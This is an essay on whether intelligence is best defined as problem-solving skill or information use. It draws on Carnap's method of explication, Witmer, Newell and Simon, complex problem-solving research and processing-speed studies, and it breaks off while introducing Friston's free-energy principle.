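# Is intelligence best defined as problem-solving skill and the use of information?

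## What a definition of intelligence has to do

Intelligence, in ordinary speech, is the mental ability to learn, reason and deal well with the situations one meets. People attribute it to one another, and also to crows, octopuses, committees and machines. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have tried for more than a century to define it exactly, and they have not agreed. A popular answer is that intelligence is skill in solving problems and using information. Others equate it with adapting to an environment, achieving goals, learning efficiently or doing well on mental tests. The choice of definition affects what a school psychologist should test and whether a brilliant criminal counts as being as intelligent as a brilliant doctor.

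Intelligence is hard to define partly for historical reasons. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published the first useful intelligence test in France in 1905. According to Urbina and Dillon's encyclopedia article *Intelligence* (2024), psychologists had not given the concept much thought before the test appeared, and they had to work out afterwards what it measured.

In 1921 the *Journal of Educational Psychology* published a symposium, *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, with the views of fourteen leading investigators. Thorndike defined intellect as "the power of good responses from the point of view of truth or fact". Lewis Terman equated intelligence with abstract thinking. Colvin thought a definition then in circulation, "general mental adaptability to new problems and conditions of life", was too narrow. He thought it overemphasized problems when what mattered was the capacity to learn,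 which even an animal that learns only by trial and error has. He found "adaptation to environment" too broad because it included the instincts of ants, bees and wasps. This disagreement is about which creatures have intelligence, so better wording would not resolve it.

Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman repeated the exercise in 1986 with twenty-four experts, and the framework for classifying the answers had fifty-five categories. Some contributors to the resulting book, *What is Intelligence?*, evidently found this funny. Lloyd Humphreys called his chapter "Describing the Elephant", and Earl Hunt called his "The Heffalump of Intelligence", after the animal that Winnie-the-Pooh hunts and never catches.

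The largest collection is *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, in which the computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007) gathered about seventy: eighteen from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, thirty-five from psychologists and eighteen from researchers in artificial intelligence. They were hopeful because many of the definitions seemed to them to mean the same thing in different words. Urbina and Dillon are gloomier, concluding from the two surveys that expert opinion may have moved further apart between 1921 and 1986. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, still finds no widely accepted definition. Legg and Hutter are right that the same few words recur (learn, adapt, solve, new), but the example of Colvin's bees shows that two definitions with nearly the same vocabulary can count different animals as intelligent.

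Most of the collection falls into six families, and a short specimen gives the flavour of each.

- Problem solving: the psychologist Walter Bingham wrote in 1937 that he would use the word for an organism's ability to solve new problems.
- Information: Humphreys described intelligence as what results from acquiring, storing, retrieving, combining and comparing information and conceptual skills, and using them in new contexts.
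- Adaptation: Rudolf Pintner, another of the 1921 contributors, defined it as the ability to adapt oneself adequately to relatively new situations in life.
- Goals: John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, called it "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". Legg and Hutter's own definition belongs here.
- Learning: Herbert Woodrow called it "the capacity to acquire capacity".
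- Test performance: the psychologist Edwin Boring proposed, in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), that intelligence is what intelligence tests measure.

Plenty of definitions belong to several families at once. A statement that fifty-two experts signed in the 1990s mentions reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, comprehending complex ideas and learning quickly. A list of this kind offends nobody, but it gives no guidance about an agent that solves problems superbly and learns slowly. (An agent, here and throughout, is anything that takes in information and acts, whether a person, an animal, a group or a machine.)

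### Reporting, stipulating and replacing

People who argue over definitions may be trying to do different things. A lexicographer reports how people already use a word, so a mismatch with usage counts against the definition. Someone who stipulates a meaning doesn't have to match existing usage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008), for example, invents the word "raimex" and stipulates that it means a rational, imaginative, experiencing being. Nobody can refute a stipulation like this, but nobody has to adopt it either. Sternberg, Kaufman and Grigorenko, in *Applied Intelligence*, give the example of a ten-year-old who may produce an excellent definition of "a fair allowance" and still have trouble convincing her father.

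Some definitions are mixed, keeping the core of an existing concept and rebuilding the rest for a purpose. After astronomers found more and more bodies resembling the known planets, the International Astronomical Union ruled in 2006 that a planet must orbit the Sun, be massive enough to be nearly round, and have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. The ruling excluded Pluto but kept the other eight planets. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* treats it as a simple and largely unproblematic case of explication, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's term for replacing a vague concept with an exact one. Carnap gave his fullest account of the method in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950).

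Carnap's stock example was fish. As Brun (2015) explains in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, the everyday concept suits fishmongers. Biologists replaced it with a concept Carnap called *piscis*, roughly a cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate. Whales counted as fish in the old sense but are not *piscis*.

Carnap named four criteria for judging such a replacement. One is similarity, meaning that people can use the new concept in most of the cases where they used the old one, although he allowed considerable differences. Chen imagines someone who defines intelligence as the time a person takes to run 100 metres. This definition is exact and simple, but it fails the similarity criterion because nobody uses "intelligent" to mean fast at running.

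The new concept should also be exact, with explicit rules for its use that connect it to other scientific concepts. Chen criticises the Cambridge Dictionary for defining intelligence through the ability to "understand and learn well", because understanding is about as unclear as intelligence. The concept should also be fruitful, meaning that scientists can use it to state many general laws, or logicians many theorems. A fruitful concept of intelligence would support generalisations about who learns what, how quickly, and what else they are good at. Simplicity comes last, and Carnap used it mainly to choose between concepts that already did well on the other criteria.

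All of these are matters of degree. Carnap concluded that, strictly speaking, it makes no good sense to call an explication right or wrong, and that one should ask whether it is more satisfactory than its rivals. Most serious definitions of intelligence are best read this way, because their proposers wanted to improve on common usage and hoped the change would be useful to science. One awkward example is therefore not enough to reject a definition. When biologists stopped counting whales as fish, they gained a concept that fitted their theory. A theorist whose definition counts a thermostat as slightly intelligent, or a great poet as slightly stupid, has to show a comparable gain.

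The philosopher Peter Strawson objected in 1963 that to replace a concept is "to change the subject", not to solve the philosophical problem about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, gives Carnap's answer that many such problems arise only because ordinary words are vague and ambiguous, and disappear once the words are made exact. Strawson's objection still has some force for intelligence. Anyone who wonders whether a skilled murderer is really intelligent is wondering about the ordinary concept, and a formula for ranking computer programs might give an answer without addressing that question.

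Carnap did have a safeguard against this. Before proposing any exact concept, he required the theorist to clarify the vague one informally, by giving clear examples of what it does and doesn't cover and sorting out any ambiguity. When he did this for "probability", he found that scholars who had attacked one another's definitions for years were trying to define two different concepts, both worth defining. One was degree of confirmation, or how strongly the evidence supports a hypothesis, as when a historian says that a letter is probably a forgery. The other was relative frequency in the long run, as when a gambler says that a die has a one-in-six probability of showing a four. Neither can replace the other, and Carnap held that no broader concept covers both.

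The word "intelligence" may also cover more than one concept. In Haier, Flynn and Sternberg's *Can we define Intelligence?* (2016), the psychologist James Flynn argues that intelligence needs defining on two levels, one of which must supply a mathematically measured concept so that researchers can check, for instance, whether IQ scores predict achievement at school. He was answering Arthur Jensen, who had given up on the concept because researchers didn't agree on it and nobody could measure it directly. Flynn's levels differ in precision but might still belong to a single concept. A split like the one in probability would go deeper. Some people may use the word to mean cleverness in finding means, and others to mean good judgement about life as a whole. Or some may mean the power to learn, and others what a person can already do.

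Chen would prefer a single concept, so that "more intelligent" means the same thing when comparing two people as when comparing two machines. That would be convenient, but convenience isn't evidence that the word has a single meaning. Cases in which the candidate concepts lead to opposite answers would be better evidence of whether it does.

### Distinctions that everyday talk runs together

A definition of intelligence has to be clear about whether it concerns capacity or performance, because a person can have either without the other. A sleeping chess master has the capacity to find a winning move but is not using it, while a beginner who moves at random may happen to play one. The psychologist Hans Eysenck called the biological basis of mental ability Intelligence A, the way it shows itself in real life Intelligence B, and the level of performance on mental tests Intelligence C.

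Tests record performance, and inferring capacity from performance requires an assumption, which Colvin spelled out in 1921. A vocabulary test shows which words a child has learned. It is evidence of the ability to learn only if the children taking it have had the same opportunity to learn the words. If one child had a tutor and another had no books, equal scores do not indicate equal capacity. Thorndike judged a score by what it predicts about other intellectual tasks. He thought that, for a twelve-year-old with ordinary schooling, it would predict book-learning rather accurately, success with machines, crops or merchandise less accurately, and success in thinking about people and their passions perhaps least accurately.

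A definition also has to distinguish final goals from instrumental ones. A student learns anatomy to pass an examination, wants to pass to become a surgeon, and wants to become a surgeon because she cares about relieving pain. Relieving pain is her final goal, which she pursues for its own sake. The others are instrumental goals, which she pursues only as means. James Albus, an engineer who worked on intelligent machines, included this distinction in his definition, which describes success as achieving subgoals that support the system's ultimate goal. An instrumental goal can be a mistake, as when the student revises from the wrong syllabus. It is much harder to say whether a final goal can be a mistake, or whether having a bad one shows any lack of intelligence, and philosophers have disagreed about this since antiquity.

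Finally, an ability is different from the use someone makes of it. A burglar who can carry off a safe is strong, even though he uses his strength to steal. Psychologists have disagreed about whether intelligence can be separated from its use in the same way. The British psychologist Cyril Burt called it "intellectual and not emotional or moral", while the American George Stoddard listed "social value" among the marks of intelligent activity.

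In practice, the line between intelligence and other traits is hard to draw, even for those who believe in it. Thorndike estimated that people who sorted human behaviour into matters of intellect, character, skill and taste would agree in about ninety per cent of cases, but would very seldom agree if they had to make the division absolute. He thought it unwise to spend much time separating intelligence sharply from persistence, knowledge, or moral and aesthetic tastes. Colvin suspected that intelligence tests were partly tests of character already. A child who gives up early scores badly, whatever the reason. These difficulties don't disprove the distinction, since two things can differ in principle and still be hard to measure separately, but test scores alone can't show where intelligence ends and other traits begin.

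### The poisoner and the fishery

Two imagined cases put every definition of intelligence under strain.

In the poisoner case, a man wants a relative's money. He studies what he needs to know, anticipates what a doctor and a detective would look for, and poisons the relative so that everyone takes the death for an illness. He inherits the money and spends it as he had hoped to. Nobody ever suspects him, and he never regrets what he did. These last details matter because if he were caught, or if guilt ruined his life, one could say that he had miscalculated.

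In the fishery case, a coastal community lives by fishing. Its members build better boats, learn to read the currents, design nets that let fewer fish escape, and tell one another where the shoals are. They solve each practical problem with ingenuity, and the catch rises. Over the years the fish get smaller and the boats have to go further out, which anyone who thought about it would recognize as a warning. Eventually too few fish are left to replace those caught, the stock collapses, and the community loses its food and its living.

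Both cases involve a harmful end, meaning a final goal, or the foreseeable result of pursuing one, that seriously harms others or the agent itself. The poisoner gets what he wants and harms someone else. By his own standards nothing has gone wrong, so anyone who wants to call him less than fully intelligent must criticize his goal or his indifference to his victim. The fishing community wanted to go on living by the sea, but its own skill made that impossible, so a critic can fault it without objecting to its goals.

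A person who hesitates to call the fishing community intelligent may be responding to the damage it does or to the way it defeats its own aims, and she cannot tell which from that case alone. The poisoner does damage without defeating his own aims. If she does not hesitate to call him intelligent, the damage was not what troubled her about the fishing community.

The fishery is also a difficult case because the agent is a group. Each crew may reason correctly that a neighbour will catch any fish it spares, so every crew may act sensibly while the community destroys what it lives on. Under a definition that covers both individuals and groups, the crews may therefore count as intelligent even though the community does not.

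## Intelligence as the ability to solve new problems

The fishing crews and the poisoner are both good at solving problems, and on one popular view that is enough to make them intelligent. The American psychologist Lightner Witmer stated this view most briefly in *Intelligence? A Definition* (1922): "Intelligence is the ability to solve a new problem." Bingham's 1937 definition is nearly the same. Researchers in artificial intelligence have tended to emphasize the difficulty of the problems rather than their newness. In Legg and Hutter's collection, Marvin Minsky defines intelligence as the ability to solve hard problems. Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum define it as the power to quickly find an adequate solution in a space of possibilities that seems immense beforehand.

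Witmer used "new" to exclude habit. A problem is new to a person or group if they have no ready method for it from earlier practice or instruction, even if others have already solved it. Someone adding 48,317 and 2,906 has probably never seen that sum before, but the problem is not new to her because she already knows how to add.

Witmer also measured how new a problem was for a group by the ratio of successes to failures in that group. At his clinic, children tried to fit eleven blocks into a board. No two-year-old had ever managed it, but about a quarter of three-year-olds did, at most half of four-year-olds did, and nearly all six-year-olds did. A three-year-old who fitted the blocks had therefore beaten odds of three to one, and Witmer called a person intelligent if he expected her to beat such odds in a large number of tasks. He recognized that the measure works only if the children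 have similar backgrounds, since the problem isn't new to a three-year-old who has the same board at home.

### What a problem is

The psychologist Karl Duncker held that an organism has a problem whenever it wants to reach a goal and does not know how. *Complex problem solving—single ability or complex phenomenon?* adopts this definition. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first problem-solving computer programs in the 1950s, gave a more exact one in their *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* (1976), where a problem consists of a test that recognizes a solution and a generator that produces candidates for it. Chess players, for example, can recognize checkmate and produce legal moves, but they have to search among those moves because they have no procedure that directly produces a winning strategy.

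A problem has a starting state, a set of permitted moves that turn one state into another, and a test for whether the goal has been reached. The states that the moves can reach make up the problem space. The psychologist John Anderson (1993) illustrates this in *Problem Solving and Learning* with the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. It has three pegs and, in its simplest interesting version, three discs, stacked at the start on the left peg with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move the whole stack to the right peg one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

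Each disc can be on any of three pegs, and the size rule fixes the order of the discs on a peg, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 legal states. The shortest solution takes seven moves. Before the large disc can move, the other two must both be on the middle peg, which takes three moves. The large disc then crosses in one move, and putting the other two on top of it takes three more. A solver who picks legal moves at random will eventually reach the goal, but only one of the 1,086 legal seven-move sequences from the start ends there.

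People usually do better than this by a method that Newell and Simon called means-ends analysis. The solver looks for the most important difference between the present state and the goal, and then for a move that would remove it. If something blocks that move, removing the obstacle becomes a subgoal, and she applies the same method to the subgoal. In the puzzle it goes like this:

1. The large disc belongs on the right peg, but the other two are on top of it. They have to go to the middle peg, the medium disc first, and the small disc blocks the medium one. So the small disc goes to the right peg.
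2. The medium disc goes to the middle peg.
3. The small disc is now in the large disc's way, so it goes onto the medium disc.
4. The large disc goes to the right peg.
5. The medium disc has to follow, and the small disc blocks it again, so the small disc goes to the left peg.
6. The medium disc goes to the right peg.
7. The small disc goes to the right peg.

The third move takes the small disc off the peg where it must end up. A solver who made only moves that looked like progress would refuse it, and Anderson reports that people are very reluctant to take such steps. The subgoal gives them a reason to. He also reports that the time people take over a move in this puzzle is strongly correlated with the number of subgoals they must set first. The same reasoning solves the puzzle with ten discs, which has 59,049 states and takes at least 1,023 moves. The method also works outside puzzles. Newell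 and Simon's own example is a father who wants to get his son to nursery school. He needs his car, the car needs a battery, a repair shop has batteries, and he needs a telephone to call the shop.

On this account, a lot of searching is not a sign of intelligence. Newell and Simon thought a task is a problem because it would take a lot of search if one did not apply enough intelligence to it. Their early program for proving theorems in logic typically searched about fifty branches for its harder proofs. According to their book *Human Problem Solving*, the number of possibilities to examine by brute force for the same proofs would have been hundreds or thousands of digits long. If a problem's solutions were scattered at random, one solver could do better than another only by luck.

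Witmer, by contrast, measured intelligence mainly by success. The two views lead to different judgments of the chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997 by examining an enormous number of positions. In 1976, Newell and Simon had thought this an unpromising way to play good chess, since grandmasters seldom consider more than a hundred branches. Judged by success, Deep Blue was better at solving chess problems than any person, but the champion may have been the more intelligent player if intelligence means finding good moves with less search.

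### Gignac and Szodorai's definition

In *Defining intelligence*, the psychologists Gignac and Szodorai (2024) give the most careful recent version of Witmer's idea. They define human intelligence as a person's "maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal successfully using perceptual-cognitive [processes]". They prefer this definition to the statement by fifty-two experts because that statement lists examples of intelligence but not what they have in common.

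Gignac and Szodorai say "maximal capacity" because people often don't use the intelligence they have. Some people do very well on tests but rarely exert themselves in daily life, and a definition based on usual behaviour would count them as unintelligent. Gignac and Szodorai cite a correlation of only about 0.45 between intelligence and how much people typically engage in intellectual activity. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 means a perfect one.) The drawback of their definition is that nobody ever observes a maximum. A tester sees how someone performed on one occasion and has to assume that she was trying.

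The goal must be novel because practice changes what a task demands. In Raven's matrices, for example, people work out the missing piece of a pattern. Gignac and Szodorai quote a remark that with extensive practice on this test, keeping track of subgoals would become routine and the problems would get easier. They therefore distinguish intelligence from achievement and expertise, and they criticize definitions that mention complex goals without requiring them to be new.

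"Novel problem" would be a better phrase than "novel goal", because their explanation makes clear that they mean problems the person has not met before. A cook who has to make dinner during a power cut has a familiar goal but lacks a familiar way of reaching it.

"Perceptual-cognitive processes" are the means of reaching the goal, and include attention, seeing, hearing, combining sensory information, and the thinking that depends on them. Gignac and Szodorai think a definition that omits the means, as Legg and Hutter's does, cannot distinguish human thought from computation. For machines, they replace "perceptual-cognitive processes" with "computational algorithms" and keep the rest of the definition. This produces two parallel definitions, whereas Chen wants a single one, and leaves open how to compare a person with a program that reaches the same novel goal.

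They also give a version for testers, in which the novel goal becomes a "novel standardized task with veridical scoring". Everyone gets the same instructions, and answers are right or wrong by a standard on which experts agree. Their example, a vocabulary question about the word "ambiguous", fits badly with the requirement that the task be novel. Someone who picks the right meaning has almost certainly met the word before, so they are not solving a new problem, though the question may still be evidence of the ability to learn, as Colvin held.

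### Running a shirt factory

The puzzles in intelligence tests are short and clearly defined, and they include all the information needed to solve them. From the late 1970s, some psychologists objected that real problems are very different, and spoke scornfully of "test intelligence". They built computer simulations in which people ran a small town, a power station or a firefighting crew. Süß and Kretzschmar (2018) explain in *Impact of Cognitive Abilities and Prior Knowledge on Complex Problem Solving Performance* that these simulations had many connected variables, some of them hidden, and changed even when the player did nothing. The goals were often vague and sometimes conflicted. If intelligence is the ability to solve new problems, people who do well on intelligence tests should also do well in these simulations.

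The best-known simulation is the *Tailorshop*, a shirt factory. The player buys machines and materials, hires workers, sets the price of shirts and decides how much to spend on advertising, then runs the factory for a month to see the results. The version that Süß and Kretzschmar report has twenty-seven variables, ten of which the player controls. In 1990, each of 137 students from Berlin high schools managed two such factories for twelve simulated months. To score them, the researchers ranked the students by the factory's total assets at the end of each run and combined the two ranks.

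Success correlated only 0.22 with general intelligence, 0.34 with reasoning ability, and 0.51 with what the students knew about this particular factory before they took charge. In a statistical model of how these factors relate, reasoning had no significant direct effect on success and worked mainly through knowledge. Süß and Kretzschmar offer two explanations. Good reasoners may have learned more economics over the years, or they may have been better at working out how an unfamiliar factory behaves. Only the second is solving a new problem in Witmer's sense, and the study can't distinguish between the two explanations.

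*Complex problem solving and intelligence* (Stadler, Becker and colleagues, 2015) pooled 47 studies, with 60 independent samples and 13,740 participants, and found an average correlation of 0.433 between complex problem solving and intelligence. Süß and Kretzschmar give the 95 per cent confidence interval as 0.37 to 0.49, and the average correlation for reasoning alone as 0.47. A correlation of 0.433 means that differences on one measure account for about a fifth of the differences on the other. This is a substantial link, but many people could still do well on one measure and badly on the other.

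The type of simulation makes a large difference. The average was 0.34 for realistic worlds like the *Tailorshop* and 0.58 for a newer kind of test that uses several very small systems. In MicroDYN, the most widely used of these newer tests, a system might have three inputs and three outputs, whose labels don't indicate how they are connected. The player experiments for a few minutes, draws a diagram of the connections, and tries to steer the system through four rounds.

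These tests are more reliable because each player tackles several separate systems, but they may no longer address the original question. Funke, Fischer and Holt (2017), in *When Less Is Less*, point out that changing one input at a time and watching what happens solves nearly every MicroDYN item. In one study, use of this strategy correlated 0.97 with how much players learned about the systems. Someone who learned the strategy in a chemistry lesson does not face a novel problem. MicroDYN may correlate highly with intelligence tests partly because it has become more like one.

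The lower figure for realistic worlds is just as uncertain. Funke and colleagues compare three studies that related reasoning to the *Tailorshop* by similar statistical methods and got 0.24, 0.76 and 0.86. They suspect that the lowest figure came partly from treating the months of a single run as separate measurements, even though a good decision in January can keep a factory profitable until December. Süß and Kretzschmar conclude that there is too little evidence for an ability to solve complex problems that is separate from reasoning and knowledge. That seems right, and it mildly supports the definition. The tests and the simulations differ less in whom they identify as intelligent than in how noisy their measurements are and how much they depend on what people already know.

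### Chen's objections

Chen examines the definition of intelligence as "the ability to solve complex problems" and considers the word "complex" its greatest weakness. The definition needs some such word, because solving simple problems doesn't distinguish the intelligent from the rest. Mice run mazes in a split second, and certain slime moulds find the shortest path through one, but nobody concludes that they are more intelligent than a person who takes longer. But a problem that is complex for one agent may be simple for another with different equipment, and Chen finds no measure of complexity that holds for all agents. Specialists have also had trouble defining complex problem solving, which a 2005 paper called "a field in search of a definition". In *Complex Problem Solving Beyond the Psychometric Approach*, Schoppek, Kluge and colleagues (2018) report that researchers still disagree over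 whether MicroDYN has provided a definition.

Researchers agree on several features of a complex problem, such as hidden connections and conflicting goals, and these don't depend on who is trying to solve it. The features distinguish running a shirt factory from doing a jigsaw, but they don't provide a scale of complexity. A better reply is to drop "complex" and go back to "new". Whether a problem is new also depends on the agent, but we can settle it by looking at the agent's history. A mouse that has learned the maze is no longer solving a new problem. The slime mould is harder to exclude because it has had no practice or instruction. It has inherited a way of growing that finds short paths, so to exclude it the definition has to count inherited methods as ready methods.

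Requiring the problems to be new makes the definition more exact, although it can be hard to apply. Chen notes that computer programs learn from huge amounts of internet text, which may include the questions people later test them on, making it hard to tell which questions were new. Newness also gives no common scale for ranking very different agents. Witmer's odds come from a group of similar children, and no such group includes a crow, a surgeon and a chess program.

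Chen also worries that telling two very intelligent agents apart might require problems so hard that no human knows the answer. Newell and Simon's distinction between testing solutions and generating them helps here, because recognizing a solution can be much easier than finding one. A mediocre chess player can confirm a checkmate she would never have found. The distinction helps less with a plan for a city's next fifty years, because there is no agreed test for such a plan.

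The next objection is that the definition doesn't settle whether an agent that solves one kind of problem superbly is more intelligent than one that solves many kinds fairly well. Deep Blue and AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, could do nothing but play their games. Witmer gave a partial answer in 1922, when he called the ability to solve new problems in one field specialized intelligence and held that general intelligence is proportional to the area over which the ability is spread. Deep Blue therefore had a great deal of specialized intelligence and almost no general intelligence. This division is sensible, but it doesn't settle how much skill at chess makes up for ignorance of everything else. If one agent beats another in every field, the definition is enough to rank them. Otherwise someone has to decide how much each field matters, and a psychologist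 such as Howard Gardner, who believes in several separate intelligences, would not expect a single ranking anyway.

In one objection, Chen imagines an ordinary person inside a robot with superhuman strength, speed and precision. She could solve many problems that she couldn't before, such as getting a car out of a ravine, but she would be no more intelligent. Chen argues that intelligence therefore can't simply be the ability to solve problems.

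Gignac and Szodorai's clause about perceptual-cognitive processes answers this objection, because the robot adds physical strength rather than cognitive ability. In Newell and Simon's terms, the robot gives its driver new moves and therefore a different problem space to search, but she chooses among the moves no better than before. If each disc in the Tower of Hanoi weighed a tonne, only the person in the robot could solve it, but she would still have to work out which peg the smallest disc goes to first. A fair comparison of two agents should give them the same moves and test which one chooses better.

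The reply is harder to apply when the equipment is used for some of the thinking. If the driver has a notebook instead of the robot, she can keep track of twenty subgoals rather than four. She will then choose better moves, although the notebook has no physical strength or mind of its own. One can say that the woman is as intelligent as before but that the woman and her notebook together are a more intelligent agent, much as a committee can be more intelligent than its members. We therefore can't apply the definition until someone specifies what counts as part of the agent.

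### Finding and framing the problem

All the problems so far had their moves and goals specified in advance. Much of what people admire as intelligence comes earlier, in noticing a problem or finding a good way to describe it. Newell and Simon themselves gave an example. Thirty-two tiles, each the size of two squares, exactly cover the sixty-four squares of a chessboard. If we remove two diagonally opposite corner squares, can thirty-one tiles cover the remaining sixty-two?

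Trying every arrangement would take a person too long, but the colours of the squares show that none can work. Opposite corners have the same colour, so the damaged board has thirty-two squares of one colour and thirty of the other, and every tile must cover one square of each. The person who sees this has switched from thinking about arrangements to thinking about colours, rather than finding a cleverer way to search the arrangements. Newell and Simon would have considered a program highly intelligent if it had found this argument, but they admitted that how a solver gets from one description of a problem to another was largely unexplored. Decades later, the psychologist Stellan Ohlsson (2012) still called their theory "seriously incomplete", partly because it doesn't explain where problem spaces come from.

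Newell and Simon suggested in reply that finding a good description may itself be a search, through possible descriptions instead of possible solutions. If so, framing a problem is a kind of problem solving. This works well for the chessboard, where the solver already has a question and can tell when a description has led to the answer. It also fits a doctor who notices that all her sick patients drink from the same well, since she already wanted to keep people healthy. It works less well for a mathematician who asks a new question that turns out to be worth a century of work, because she had no test in advance for a good question. One can still say that she solved the problem of what to ask, but then almost any successful thinking counts as problem solving. Newell accepted this and held that all higher-level cognition is problem solving. A definition that broad loses much of the exactness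 that Newell and Simon's account had given it.

### The two cases

The poisoner is intelligent on every version of this definition. He had no ready method for getting the money without suspicion, and he worked one out. Chen doubts whether a machine deserves a high rating if it achieves excellent sales by deceiving people and has no idea of the consequences, but the poisoner understands the consequences and doesn't care. The definition would have to restrict the goals that count to rate him lower for that, and neither Witmer's nor Gignac and Szodorai's does. Witmer listed disregard of authority among the character traits that most often go with creative imagination. If the man had already poisoned four relatives in the same way, the fifth murder would be less of a sign of intelligence, but only because he had had practice.

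Whether the fishing community succeeded depends on which problem it faced. Simon and Newell distinguish the task environment, the task as an outside observer would describe it, from the problem space, the solver's own version of the task. In the community's version, the possible moves were better boats and finer nets, and success meant a larger catch. The community solved that problem brilliantly. An observer would have included the rate at which fish replace themselves, and would say that the community failed at its real problem because it never formulated that problem.

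Duncker's definition supports the observer's description. The community wanted to go on living by the sea and did not know how, so it had that problem whether or not anyone put it into words. But the definitions of the ability to solve new problems given by Witmer and by Gignac and Szodorai include no rule for choosing between the two descriptions. The designers of a simulation have to make the same choice when they decide how long it should run. If a fishing simulation stopped after twelve months, as the *Tailorshop* does, this community would rank near the top, but the same decisions would put it near the bottom if the simulation ran for thirty years.

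## Intelligence as the processing and use of information

The fishing community had evidence that its stock was running out. The fish were getting smaller and the boats had to go further to find them. If intelligence is skill with information, what counts is what an agent does with evidence like this. People who hold this view have made three different claims:

- Processing: an intelligent agent takes in, stores and combines information well.
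- Prediction: an intelligent agent forecasts accurately what will happen.
- Benefit: an intelligent agent turns information to its own advantage.

The claims are not always true together. A man who memorises the railway timetables of countries he will never visit processes a great deal of information and can predict when the trains will leave, but he gains nothing from it unless he enjoys it.

### Processing speed and working memory

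Humphreys's definition, which lists operations on information, is mainly about processing. Legg and Hutter's collection includes another such definition, by the computer scientist Hideyuki Nakashima, who defines intelligence as the ability to process information properly in a complex environment. Nakashima adds that the standard for proper processing is not set beforehand and that the agent acquires it by processing information.

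Sternberg tried to break the processing involved in reasoning into its components. Someone who completes the analogy "lawyer is to client as doctor is to ..." has to encode the terms, infer how lawyers relate to clients, map lawyers onto doctors, and apply the same relation to arrive at "patient". On this view, people differ in intelligence because they differ in which components they use and how well they carry them out.

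Other psychologists looked for simpler processes. *The Search for the Elusive Basic Processes Underlying Human Intelligence* describes a task that Earl Hunt and his colleagues used. People see two letters and say whether they are physically the same, like T and T, or the same only in name, like T and t. The name judgment takes longer, and Hunt interpreted the extra time as the time a person needs to retrieve a letter's name from long-term memory. Jensen measured how quickly people respond when any of several signals might appear, because he thought intelligence might depend on how fast neurons conduct impulses.

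Reaction times also depend on how fast people move their hands. *A strong link between speed of visual discrimination and cognitive ageing* describes the inspection-time task, which avoids this problem. The tester briefly shows two lines of obviously different lengths, and the person says which is longer. Almost everyone is right when the lines stay up for long enough and everyone is guessing when they vanish fast enough, but people differ in how much time they need to see the lines.

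*Binet's Error* explains the reasoning behind such tasks by comparing people to computers. The tasks are easy enough for everybody to get right, so everybody presumably runs the same program, and those with faster processors finish sooner. A faster processor would help with every kind of mental work. The main rival explanation is that people differ in cognitive control, meaning how well they direct their attention and thinking.

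Mental speed is modestly linked to intelligence test scores. Sheppard and Vernon's 2008 review of 172 studies found an average correlation of −0.24, which is negative because more intelligent people take less time. Differences on one measure account for about 6 per cent of the differences on the other. This figure probably understates the link, because early researchers usually compared one speed task with one intelligence test, and *Fluid Intelligence Emerges from Representing Relations* points out that any single task also measures things peculiar to itself. With broad sets of reaction-time tasks, the overlap rises to between about 20 and 50 per cent. *The Lothian Birth Cohort 1936*, which describes a long-running study of ageing, reports that meta-analyses also find that inspection time correlates "moderately highly" with ability scores.

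Working memory, the ability to hold a few items in mind while doing something with them, as in mental arithmetic, is more closely linked to intelligence than speed is. *Intelligence, creativity, and cognitive control* reports a meta-analysis that found an average correlation of 0.48 between the two, which means that working memory statistically accounts for about 23 per cent of the differences in intelligence between people. The correlation is markedly higher when researchers use several tests of each ability and estimate what the tests share. In some studies it was so close to 1 that psychologists wondered whether working memory and general intelligence were the same thing, but later reanalyses found that they were not.

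These studies mostly measure people once and look for patterns, so they can't show what causes what. Hagemann, Ihmels and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment that used secondary tasks to keep working memory busy. They concluded that fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar material, is "(much) more than working memory capacity". Researchers could also check whether working memory matters more on test items that require people to hold more in mind. But when Frischkorn and Oberauer (2021) simulated three theories in which limited working memory capacity does cause its link with fluid intelligence, they found that almost any pattern across the items could result, so this check can't show whether working memory is a cause.

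The cause of the correlation between speed and intelligence is just as unclear. Schubert, Hagemann and Frischkorn (2017), in *Is General Intelligence Little More Than the Speed of Higher-Order Processing?*, list two kinds of explanation. Some appeal to a property of the whole brain, such as the insulation of its nerve fibres, and others to a single process, such as how cleanly a person accumulates evidence before deciding. *Neurocognitive Psychometrics of Intelligence* stresses that a reaction time is the sum of the times taken by several processes, so a quick response doesn't show which process was quick.

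Even a complete explanation would not make processing the definition of intelligence. These studies all use test scores as the measure of intelligence and look for what correlates with them. Engine size correlates with a car's top speed, but nobody defines speed as engine size. A pocket calculator does sums faster than any person and keeps more digits in memory, but hardly anyone calls it more intelligent. Speed and memory seem to partly explain why some people are more intelligent than others, given that people already have roughly the same mental equipment and use it for roughly the same things.

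### Predicting well and the dark room

Prediction offers a clearer standard of proper processing, because forecasts turn out right or wrong. Chen gives the example of a student who has just moved house and expects a thirty-minute walk to school. After twenty minutes she is only halfway, so she revises her forecast and starts to run. According to a theory called predictive processing, brains constantly predict what will happen next and reduce the error when they are wrong.

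The neuroscientist Karl Friston gave this idea a mathematical form in his free-energy principle. It begins with surprise, which here means the negative logarithm of the probability that an agent's model of the world gives to an observation. With natural logarithms, an observation with a probability of one half has a surprise of 0.69, and one with a probability of one in a hundred has a surprise of 4.6. An agent usually can't calculate its surprise, because it would have to consider every possible cause of what it observes. It can reduce a related quantity, free energy, which *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* gives as

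F = D[q(s) ‖ p(s|o)] − ln p(o)

Here o is the observation and s is the hidden state of the world that caused it. The agent's current beliefs about s are q(s), and p(s|o) is what it should believe after the observation, according to Bayes' theorem. D measures how far apart the two are. It is zero if they match and positive otherwise, so free energy is never less than surprise.

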